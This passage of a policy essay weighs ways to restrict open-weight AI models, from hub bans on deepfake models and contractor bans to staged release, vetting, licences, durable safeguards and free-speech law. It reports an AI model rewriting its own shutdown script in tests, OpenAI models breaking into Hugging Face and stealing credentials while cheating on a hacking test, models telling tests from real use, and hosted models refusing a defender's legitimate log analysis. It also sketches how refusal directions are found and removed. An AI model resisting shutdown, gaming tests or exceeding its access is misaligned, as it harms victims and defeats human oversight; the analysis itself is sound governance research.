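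Civitai went on to delete at least 50,000 models of real people. But relying on payment firms to regulate sites has serious faults. These firms don't have to publish their evidence or hear appeals, and they may object to lawful pornography as readily as to abuse. They also have little power over a site that can operate without card payments, and Civitai turned to cryptocurrency.

Users had short notice of the ban, and some used the time to copy models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how hundreds of people joined an archiving effort and re-uploaded the models. The reporter found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face by checking Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. The copies had generic names, so searching for a celebrity would not have found them. Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed up for nearly five months despite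 repeated requests for removal.

About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on one hub. The ban may have kept the rest out of easy reach, but the archivists were still working and there may have been copies elsewhere. People also probably saved the most popular models first, so if downloads were concentrated on a few models, that tenth could have met most of the demand.

Hugging Face could have done more, because Civitai already had a fingerprint for every file. Technology companies share fingerprints of known child-abuse images, and hubs could do the same with models they ban. They would also need the same rules on which models to ban. Hawkins and colleagues thought Hugging Face's policy probably banned models of people who had not consented, while 404 Media found no explicit ban in it.

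None of this affects hosted models. In January 2026, users of xAI's Grok, a closed model, generated as many as 7,751 sexualized images in one hour, many showing women who had not consented.

### Limiting who may use a model

A government can also allow downloads but restrict use. The simplest restriction is to ban a model from government devices, as Texas and Australia did with DeepSeek in early 2025 amid fears about data reaching China. That concern applies to DeepSeek's app, which sends users' questions to the company's servers, but is much weaker for a downloaded copy running on an agency's own machines, which doesn't need to contact DeepSeek.

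A downloaded copy could still contain a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular signal. Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* quotes Senator Tom Cotton's warning that "auditing produces limited assurances" against this. In July 2026, Cotton asked the Commerce Department to ban Chinese models for federal agencies and their contractors. ThePrint's *US lawmakers propose to introduce ‘No Adversarial AI Act’* explains that an earlier bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025, would have applied only to agencies and allowed exemptions for purposes such as research.

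Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, have since investigated private companies, starting in April 2026 with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). In July they wrote to DoorDash, conceding that Chinese open models can be capable, cheap and easy to customize (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The investigation covered consumer platforms, business software and systems with access to sensitive commercial or personal information (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026).

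A ban on use by contractors, as Cotton proposed, could work even if anyone could still download the models. A federal contractor signs certifications, keeps records and employs people who might report a violation. If it lied to the government, it could lose its contracts and pay heavy penalties. Few companies would risk this to save money on AI, so officials would not have to monitor downloads. MacCarthy's argument that a ban would make a model unattractive to ordinary companies is strongest for contractors.

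But the ban would only prevent harms that come from lawful use, such as a backdoor in a contractor's software. It wouldn't affect ransomware gangs, which don't work under federal contracts. And if the worry is about contractors, there is no need to stop a student from downloading the model.

The hardest part would be deciding what counts as using a Chinese model. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to build its Composer 2. If the ban exempted such products, a backdoor in Kimi might survive in a tool with an American name. If it covered them, a contractor would need to know which model each piece of software it bought was built on. Airbnb says that it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through approved US-based providers. This reduces the risk to data but not the risk of backdoors, so a ban should specify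 which risk it addresses. Requiring suppliers to disclose the base model would be a sensible first step, and contractors could not comply with a broad ban without such a requirement.

### Whether restrictions just move the problem

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions that offer no supervised alternative tend to push people towards informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do, and the danger would not necessarily fall. The paper predicts that more people would stay where auditors can check them if a government also provided subsidized access to models on monitored computers.

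This is plausible, but the paper's evidence is mostly indirect. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which shows that some buyers evade export controls but not what share of them do. It also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is a useful warning about workplace bans, but it counts suspicions as well as known cases, and it doesn't distinguish an organisation where one person breaks the rule from one where everybody does. Neither example compares the use of an open model before and after a restriction.

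The best measurements concern deepfake images rather than models. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied two events in spring 2025. On 28 April the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing an important service provider. The researchers counted weekly posts on three other sites until the end of September.

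To estimate what would have happened without the law, they combined other pornographic sections of each site into a forecast that matched the deepfake section's path before the law. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the law had targeted that section. If the deepfake section departed from its forecast more than any other section did, the departure was less likely to be due to chance.

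| Site and section | Posts per week above or below forecast | Rank of the departure |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86 per cent asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as classmates and colleagues. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved the activity elsewhere. They cite a similar result from 2018, when a US law against sex trafficking closed two large advertising sites and traffic to offshore sites rose within months.

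The study shows convincingly that the two events did not suppress deepfakes on these sites, but it is less convincing about where the increase came from. MrDeepfakes had about 48,700 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so its users alone could hardly explain 737 extra posts a week on Website A. That increase also began in March, before either event, perhaps because a British online safety law was taking effect. AI image tools were also improving, which would have increased deepfake posts faster than other pornography even without a new law, and the forecast could not fully account for this.

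Enforcement had also barely begun. The Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process, and the researchers saw no sign of removals on the three sites. The study therefore tested how people reacted to a new law and the loss of one site, rather than to active enforcement. Even active enforcement might not have affected Website A, which appears to use servers in Belize and, as far as the researchers know, ignores removal requests.

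Evidence also suggests that obstacles can work even when people can get around them. Kamachee and colleagues cite research on digital piracy in which removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. The pirated copies still existed, but some people no longer bothered to look for them. Obstacles may matter even more for deepfakes because many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. But the piracy finding may not fully apply, because someone who gives up on a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants to humiliate a classmate has no such substitute.

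Kamachee and colleagues also compare three generations of Stable Diffusion. The developer filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2. A search on Civitai found 186 sexual variants of version 2, compared with 37,075 of version 1 and 19,015 of a later version, SDXL. The filter made version 2 unattractive for making sexual images, but users could keep using version 1, so the small number of variants doesn't show that they made fewer such images overall. It suggests that safeguards on one model help most when the alternatives are weak or hard to find.

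Displacement therefore does happen, but nobody has shown that it cancels out the benefit of a restriction. The result depends on who moves as well as how many. Suppose a hub removes a model and 30 per cent of its users find it elsewhere. Total harm would fall by 70 per cent if all users had caused equal harm, but by only 20 per cent if those who kept looking had caused 80 per cent of it. A restriction on hubs should therefore work better against casual bullying than against organised crime.

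### Signs that a restriction is failing

A regulator needs figures from before the rule starts, since reports of abuse can rise simply because victims learn where to send them. With that baseline, several signs would suggest that the rule is failing:

- Removed models come back. The regulator can take a random sample of them and check, a month later, how many are on other hubs. A large share would point to a need for common rules and shared fingerprints.
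- Downloads rise elsewhere by about as much as they fall on the regulated hub. File counts can mislead here, because a few popular models may account for most of the use.
- Hubs take longer to act on reports, or the same accounts keep uploading banned models.
- More models appear without a description, an author or a stated purpose. The regulator is then losing information even if the number of openly harmful models falls.
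- Reports from victims, schools and police don't fall compared with similar places that have no such rule. This is the most important sign and the slowest to appear.
- Researchers and small developers give up on lawful projects while abusers carry on much as before.
- Under a use ban, every contractor certifies that it complies, but spot checks find banned models inside its software.

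## Granting partial access instead of forbidding release

A restriction harms lawful users most when it leaves them no permitted way to use a model. Several measures fall between a ban and an unrestricted download. A developer can delay releasing the weights, widen access in steps, vet each user, let researchers work with the model on someone else's computers, or publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Developers tried several of these measures in 2026, sometimes under government pressure.

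### A delay of two weeks

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company was worried about the model's hacking skills and gave access only to selected security partners. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of the safety organization Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

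A delay prevents misuse only while it lasts, but it preserves all the benefits of open weights afterwards. Z.AI's models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so a two-week delay is short for repairs, and it is also short for outside testing. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release. At the same pace, an assessment of GLM-5.3 that began on the day of the announcement would have ended about a week after the weights came out.

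A much longer delay might not have achieved much more. According to Z.AI's own model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a base model particular skills. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so a skilled team could have tried to add those skills itself.

### Steps with conditions attached

Staged release is supposed to widen access only when the evidence supports it, whereas a delay ends on its set date even if the tests go badly. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the American company behind the open-weight Inkling models, gives each step a purpose. Defenders first use the hosted model to find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders then fine-tune it on the company's servers to build protective tools, and vetted researchers study its internals. The public gets monitored access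 before anyone decides whether to publish the weights.

Hosted fine-tuning, the most unusual of these steps, lets customers adapt the model with their own data while the provider keeps the weights and can cut off anyone who abuses it. This gives many businesses most of what they want from open weights, but it also lets an abuser get more out of the model than ordinary hosted access would. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has an interest in recommending it. The company admits that it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next step or what should stop the process. Until it does, outsiders can't tell a staged release from an open-ended delay, which was also true of GPT-2 in 2019.

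DeepSeek went further in a policy it published on 3 December 2026. A model now needs one approval for hosted use and another for open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

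- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open-weight model in that field. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes its safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the best open one but not the leading hosted ones. DeepSeek must also compare the risk with its "red lines", the outcomes it considers unacceptable, and its ethics committee must approve the release.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading hosted models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it finds, and records internally, a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

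DeepSeek tests each candidate without the filters that run on its servers, because those filters don't come with the weights. In a Concordia AI test cited by ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them.

The policy partly solves the problem of small increases in risk adding up. Any model that raises the best open level of ability reaches L2, where DeepSeek has to measure it against a red line as well as the previous release. But the line between L2 and L3 moves whenever closed models improve. Because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking, it would probably have been at L3 in June but at L2 by November, although it was no less dangerous. Outsiders also can't check the margin, since DeepSeek records it internally and draws its committee from its own staff, adding outside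 experts only when it sees a need. A regulator could borrow the levels and require developers to submit their records.

### Vetting users

Anthropic still offers Fable and Mythos as two versions of one model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An approved security firm can therefore get help that an anonymous customer can't, even though both use the same weights. Ordinary uses remain open to everyone, and Anthropic can close an approved account if someone misuses it.

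The arrangement depends on Fable's safeguards, which are all that separates a member of the public from most of what Mythos can do. The bypass that led to the June export order showed that people will look for gaps in them. Defenders who haven't applied for access can also be blocked, as Hugging Face was by closed models in July, and a company under attack can't wait long for a decision on its application. Anthropic could reduce this problem by approving likely defenders in advance.

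Who does the vetting also matters. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Officials may know more than a company about foreign intelligence services, but published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would make favouritism harder whoever does the vetting.

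Vetting is riskier when users receive the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes letting credentialed researchers download them. The scheme is modelled on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which checks who applicants are and how they will protect the data. This would preserve nearly all research on the model, but the LLaMA leak showed how quickly such a scheme can fail, and nobody can recall a leaked copy.

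The longer a vetted group has to keep a model secret, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose 50 laboratories hold the weights and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in any month. The chance of at least one leak is about 26 per cent over six months but 95 per cent over five years. If an equally capable open model will appear within four to seven months, a leak after that matters much less. Vetted downloads are therefore better suited to a model slightly ahead of the best open ones than to one that would stay dangerous for years.

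### Working with weights without taking them

In a secure research environment, researchers send their programs to the model instead of receiving a copy of it. The host runs the programs on its own machines and checks the results before releasing them. Depending on the rules, a program may read the model's internal calculations or change a temporary copy of the model, which an ordinary programming interface doesn't allow. Thinking Machines compares this kind of study to crash-testing cars.

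The main danger is that someone smuggles out the weights among the results. A host can prevent this by limiting how much data leaves each day. gpt-oss-120b is about 60 gigabytes, so copying a model of that size at 100 megabytes a day would take 600 days.

But the same limit would hinder research. For each token, gpt-oss-120b passes 2,880 numbers through each of 36 layers. At two bytes per number, a full record takes about 200 kilobytes per token, so recording one page of text (about 500 tokens) would use up the day's allowance. Researchers would have to do most of their analysis inside the environment, where the host could watch them. That is a problem if the host is the company they are investigating. A university or a government safety institute would be a better host, but it would have to protect the weights from thieves.

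These environments also need computers, staff and ongoing funding, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge. If places are scarce, well-known laboratories will probably get most of them. A research environment also doesn't help a company that wants to run the model in its own product.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

A developer can also publish the weights and rely on a licence to limit how people use them. BigCode, a research collaboration that builds code-writing models, lists forbidden uses in its licence. In theory, these restrictions apply to every copy, because anyone who shares the model or a modified version must impose the same or similar restrictions on the next user (*The BigCode Project Governance Card*, 2023).

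Most leading open models have no such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found permissive licences on 61.4 per cent of the top 500 and custom licences with usage rules on 17.8 per cent. Apache 2.0, the most common permissive licence, grants rights too broad to allow limits on use. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 under the similarly permissive MIT licence, so after the two weeks it had no contractual control over how people used the model.

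Meta's licence for Llama forbids military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. The report relied on the researchers' papers, which don't show that the army ever used the tool in the field. Meta said any such use was unauthorized, but it could not cut off access by closing an account, and a lawsuit against a Chinese military institute would have been hopeless. Özcan and colleagues conclude that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public.

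To enforce a licence, a developer has to discover the breach, identify who is responsible and find a court with power over them. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions to a hub. An expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that courts have not yet properly tested such licences, so they can create a "false sense of security". Licence terms still influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, and they give a hub a reason to remove a copy. They are suited to preventing harm by careless businesses, but are almost useless against criminals and foreign armies.

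### Where the tiered schemes draw their lines

Tiered schemes combine these measures by matching the kind of access to how dangerous the model is. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but is clearly useful to science, credentialed researchers could download it, and others could experiment with it in environments that don't expose the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these kinds of access. Özcan and colleagues don't set the thresholds themselves, but want government AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure.

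Toh and Jain sort AI systems into three tiers by purpose. Tier 1, for learning, covers deliberately limited models that anyone can download anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, adds registration, identity checks and monitoring as models become more capable, and the weights may be open or gated. Tier 3 covers systems at or near the frontier. Vetted organizations can use these through a controlled service that records what they do, but the weights are never public.

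Toh and Jain score a system from 1 to 3 on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its declared use and safety record (*S*). The highest score determines the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

This prevents a developer from offsetting a dangerous score with three harmless ones, but it would also restrict harmless systems. Toh and Jain put any system offered for operational use in aviation in Tier 3, so the developer of a small model that sorts an airline's maintenance reports might have to keep its weights private. The autonomy score also works poorly for open weights, because autonomy depends heavily on the software around a model. Someone can download a model that only answers questions and connect it to tools that act on the internet.

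The safety rule may be stricter than it looks. If people can remove a system's safeguards, the system gets the narrowest access in its tier or moves up a tier until the developer provides better evidence. People can remove the safeguards from practically any current open model, so the rule could end public downloads of most Tier 2 models.

GLM-5.3 shows how far apart the schemes are. The table assumes that Z.AI's test scores are accurate.

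| Scheme | What sets the level of access | Who decides | Probable result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Tests against thresholds for specific threats | Safety institutes develop the thresholds and developers apply them | Downloads for credentialed researchers only |
| Toh and Jain | The highest of four scores | An independent evaluation body | Controlled access for vetted organizations, with no public weights |
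| Tse and colleagues | Overall risk, compared with what society can withstand | The developer | Staged release, as actually happened |
| DeepSeek's policy | Comparison with the best open and hosted models, then red lines | The company's own committee | Open weights only with a recorded safety margin |

Özcan and colleagues and Toh and Jain disagree most about whether outsiders should ever hold frontier weights. Toh and Jain's position is safer because a provider can revoke access to a service but can't take back weights that someone has downloaded. But it makes outside researchers depend on whoever runs the service, even for a model that others will soon match. Toh and Jain also concede that some developers will publish anyway, so their scheme would slow the spread of frontier weights and make it more expensive, but wouldn't end it.

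### Safeguards that survive a download

Developers would have less need for tiers if they could build safeguards that people couldn't remove from a downloaded copy. But people can remove ordinary refusals. Researchers have found that a model's tendency to refuse depends largely on one pattern in its internal calculations, which anyone with the weights can cancel. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release.

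"Unlearning" is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but it mostly hides that knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that researchers broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Removing dangerous documents before training works much better, because the model never learns the material. The best-known test, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data without documents about biological threats. It then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tests. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training computation.

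These results are impressive, but the attack was cheap. It took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, counting six per weight per token, or roughly nine hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Renting the chip at $3 an hour would cost under $30. An attacker with $50,000 could afford nearly 2,000 times as much computing, but would also need to find enough relevant text.

A similar experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25. This removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which was small to begin with.

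Filtering also has limits that more thorough filtering can't remove. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if the user supplies it, for example through a search tool. Thinking Machines warns that a capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge by itself. It expects filtering to work well in biology, where much of the knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings.

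Hacking is probably harder to filter out because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the model still matched Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that hacking skills appear on their own. Z.AI calls its hacking ability "emergent", which suggests filtering could not have prevented it, but Axios reports that Z.AI deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks.

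Other methods are at an earlier stage. Tse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment from July 2026 that confined chosen abilities to separate parts of a model, which a developer could leave out of a release, but this has worked only in small models so far. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose a downloadable model that works properly only when its owner authorizes each question. Anyone with the file could delete a simple check, so they want to build the check into the model's calculations so that removing it costs about as much as retraining. They also prove that perfect protection is impossible, since an attacker with unlimited authorized answers can train a substitute. Their working version mainly helps an owner detect unauthorized use afterwards, which may be enough for collecting payment but is too late to stop an attack.

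### When to make safeguards a condition of release

A law that required durable safeguards would need stronger evidence than these experiments provide. Tests should show that the safeguard works in a model as large as those the law covers, since a larger model may be better at reconstructing information left out of its training data. People who did not design the safeguard should attack it with a realistic attacker's budget and with search tools switched on. Tse and colleagues note that existing tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. The tests should also measure what legitimate users lose, such as help with vaccine research.

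Marginal risk matters here too, so the requirement would do most good for models that would otherwise be the best available to an attacker.

Requiring a result would be better than requiring a method. For example, a law could require that, even after $50,000 of hostile fine-tuning, a model give a novice no more help with a biological weapon than the best open model available on a fixed date. Developers could then switch to better techniques without waiting for a new law.

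For biology, the evidence already supports a lighter requirement that developers filter their training data or explain why they haven't, because filtering costs little and hasn't reduced performance on unrelated tasks in tests. The evidence doesn't support treating a filtered model as safe. For hacking, no known safeguard comes close to meeting a strict standard, so imposing one would in practice ban open weights for the most capable coding models.

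## Research freedom and the right to publish

When a government restricts open weights, scientists outside the AI companies lose material to study. How much they lose depends on what they are trying to find out. The restriction can also conflict with the legal right to publish. American courts faced this problem in the 1990s, when a mathematician and a law professor wanted to put encryption programs online.

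### What researchers need weights for

A psychologist studying whether a chatbot's advice changes people's minds can usually work with a hosted model, because the study requires only the chatbot's answers. Other projects require more access than a hosted model provides.

| Research | Is hosted access enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring answers, for example for bias or persuasiveness | Usually | The researcher only sends questions and records replies |
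| Tracing how a model reaches an answer | No | The researcher has to read and change the model's internal calculations |
| Fine-tuning experiments | Sometimes | A provider may offer fine-tuning but screen the training data |
| Exact replication | Rarely | The provider can change or retire the model |
| Work on confidential data | Depends on the contract | The data leaves the researcher's machines |
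| Independent safety tests | Partly | Testers see the product with its filters, while an attacker with the weights would have the model without them |

Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes a model refuse a request. They run the model on a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones, record the numbers passing through each layer, and subtract one group's average from the other's. If the difference causes refusals, removing it from the model's calculations should stop them, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests too. Researchers used this method to find the pattern that people now remove to stop open models from refusing. An ordinary programming interface doesn't let researchers record these numbers or remove the pattern from them.

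Studying a model's internal calculations matters more as tests of behaviour become less reliable, because it gives researchers a second source of evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

A provider cannot withdraw a model that researchers have already downloaded, but replicating a study that used a hosted model depends on the provider keeping it available. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model used in about a hundred papers, and kept it available to researchers only after they complained.

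AISI and CAISI can ask a developer to switch off a hosted model's safeguards for a test, but independent safety testers, such as university researchers, usually can't. Many providers' terms also forbid attempts to get around the safeguards, so a researcher who finds an embarrassing flaw could lose the account needed to study it.

### How much research would be lost

Kyle Miller, Mia Hoffmann and Rebecca Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 250 papers for *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025) and identified seven kinds of use that require a model's weights. They deliberately chose research that needed the weights, so the study shows how varied such research is, but not what share of all AI research it makes up.

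A better measure would come from taking a random sample of papers on language models and checking whether each study could have used a hosted model or, if not, an older open one. The second check matters because a ban on publishing the next frontier model would leave every existing open model in place. The loss to research, like the harm from a release, has to be measured against what people already have. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments, for example, used small models, so a ban on frontier weights would not have affected them.

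Some questions do need the newest models, such as how a very capable one behaves when it detects signs of a test. As a compromise, *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" models, trained like their largest ones and distilled from them. Researchers could study the small model's internals while the large one stayed private. The paper argues that understanding models better would ease the conflict between safety and innovation. The small models would probably work well for developing research methods, which researchers can try on a small model first. They are less suited to studying behaviour that appears only in large models, and a regulator would have to check that distillation hadn't passed on dangerous skills.

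### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The models then took control of that machine, collected passwords and access keys, and spread to several groups of internal computers over a weekend. Hugging Face published its account without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI (2026) identified them as its own five days later. The models were trying to cheat on a hacking test, according to Uren.

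*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the safeguards on two hosted models, Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the security team's analysis of the attack log. The team ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used it to rebuild the timeline, list the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

A hosted account approved in advance could have dealt with the refusals, but Hugging Face needed open weights to run the model locally and keep the log in-house. The log referred to stolen passwords and keys, and sending it to another company would have exposed them further. Researchers who work with patient records or unpublished security flaws have the same reason to prefer a local model.

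The company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose and check a capable local model before they need one. A rule that blocked only models stronger than GLM-5.2 would not have hindered this investigation, although defenders may need better tools as attacks improve. Fortune (2026) called the attack one of the first real examples of its kind, so it is too early to say how often defenders will be in this position.

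### How other sciences restrict dangerous work

Physicists began holding back sensitive papers in 1940, before the American government had a system for keeping atomic research secret. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recall that one unpublished result showed graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. (Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered.)

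In a more recent case from biology, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier altered the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2011 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked for the paper's methods to be left out, then changed its mind. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing. He received it in April 2012, and the full paper came out in June.

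Weights are in some ways more like a virus sample than a paper. An American laboratory has to register with the government to keep the most dangerous pathogens, but its scientists can usually publish what they learn from them. A government could likewise restrict a model's weights and leave researchers free to publish methods, measurements and criticism. Weights are much easier to copy than a virus, which strengthens the case for controlling them. But other scientists would find it hard to check a paper about a model they can't obtain.

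Vetted access would reduce this burden. In 2024, NTIA listed it among the alternatives to unrestricted release, and researchers could do most studies of a model's internals in secure environments. For a handful of frontier models, this would probably satisfy most established laboratories. It would be worse than open release for a student with an odd idea or a team in a country the host distrusts, because they can work with an open model without asking anyone.

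The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) warned that broad rules against publishing open models, based on speculative risks, could undermine democratic values. This objection is stronger against a rule that covers hundreds of ordinary models than against one that covers only models that have shown a dangerous ability in tests.

### Bans imposed before publication

In American law, a prior restraint is a rule that stops people from publishing something without permission. Courts distrust such rules more than punishment after publication, because the public never sees what officials suppressed and can't judge whether they were right. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would endanger national security.

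Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of restraint. The "classic" kind forbids particular speech, and courts accept it only when publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think a law that made AI research papers secret would have to pass this test. The "administrative" kind requires people to apply for a licence under general rules, and courts are more willing to allow it. Mark and Scher put a licence to release model weights in this group. Both want dangerous AI restricted, and Scher works at an institute that favours halting its development, so it is more striking that they see a legal obstacle to secret research than that they think licences have a better chance in court.

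A publication ban can fail even when the case for secrecy is strong. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Six months later a newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the case. A ban on releasing one developer's weights would likewise lose much of its purpose if another developer published an equivalent model.

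The usual alternative to a prior restraint is to let people publish and punish them afterwards if they broke the law. This works badly for a dangerous model, since a fine doesn't remove the copies. A government would therefore argue that courts should let it block the publication of weights in advance. A court would first have to decide whether publishing weights is speech.

### The encryption cases

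In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code along with a paper explaining it. The US government treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes and refused him a licence for either, but he sued and won.

The government appealed, and in 1999 a three-judge panel ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Rozenshtein (2024) sets out the panel's reasoning in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The panel held that the First Amendment protects cryptographers' source code because they use it to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, since anyone could turn it into working software. The panel answered that people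 also write source code for other people to read, and that it remains expressive even if it has a practical use. The panel expressly declined to decide whether object code, the machine-readable version, is also protected.

The ruling has no legal force because the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended without another appellate decision. Judges and lawyers still cite the opinion for its reasoning.

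*Junger v. Daley* set a narrow precedent for protecting source code as speech. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code without a licence, but not the same code in electronic form. In 2000 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The export rules had changed during the case, so the court sent it back without deciding whether they were constitutional. The decision binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

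This protection can be weak. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did.

The popular Silicon Valley slogan "Code is speech" therefore overstates what these courts decided. Rozenshtein cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that almost anything communicates information about itself. For example, selling padlocks isn't speech, even though taking one apart is the best way to learn how it works.

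### Whether weights are speech

Bernstein's argument depended on people reading his code, but nobody reads weights this way. Reading a model's 120 billion weights at one per second would take about 3,800 years, and the reader would still not understand them. Rozenshtein therefore compares weights to object code. Mark and Scher agree with him about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects the training and inference code, which engineers write and discuss.

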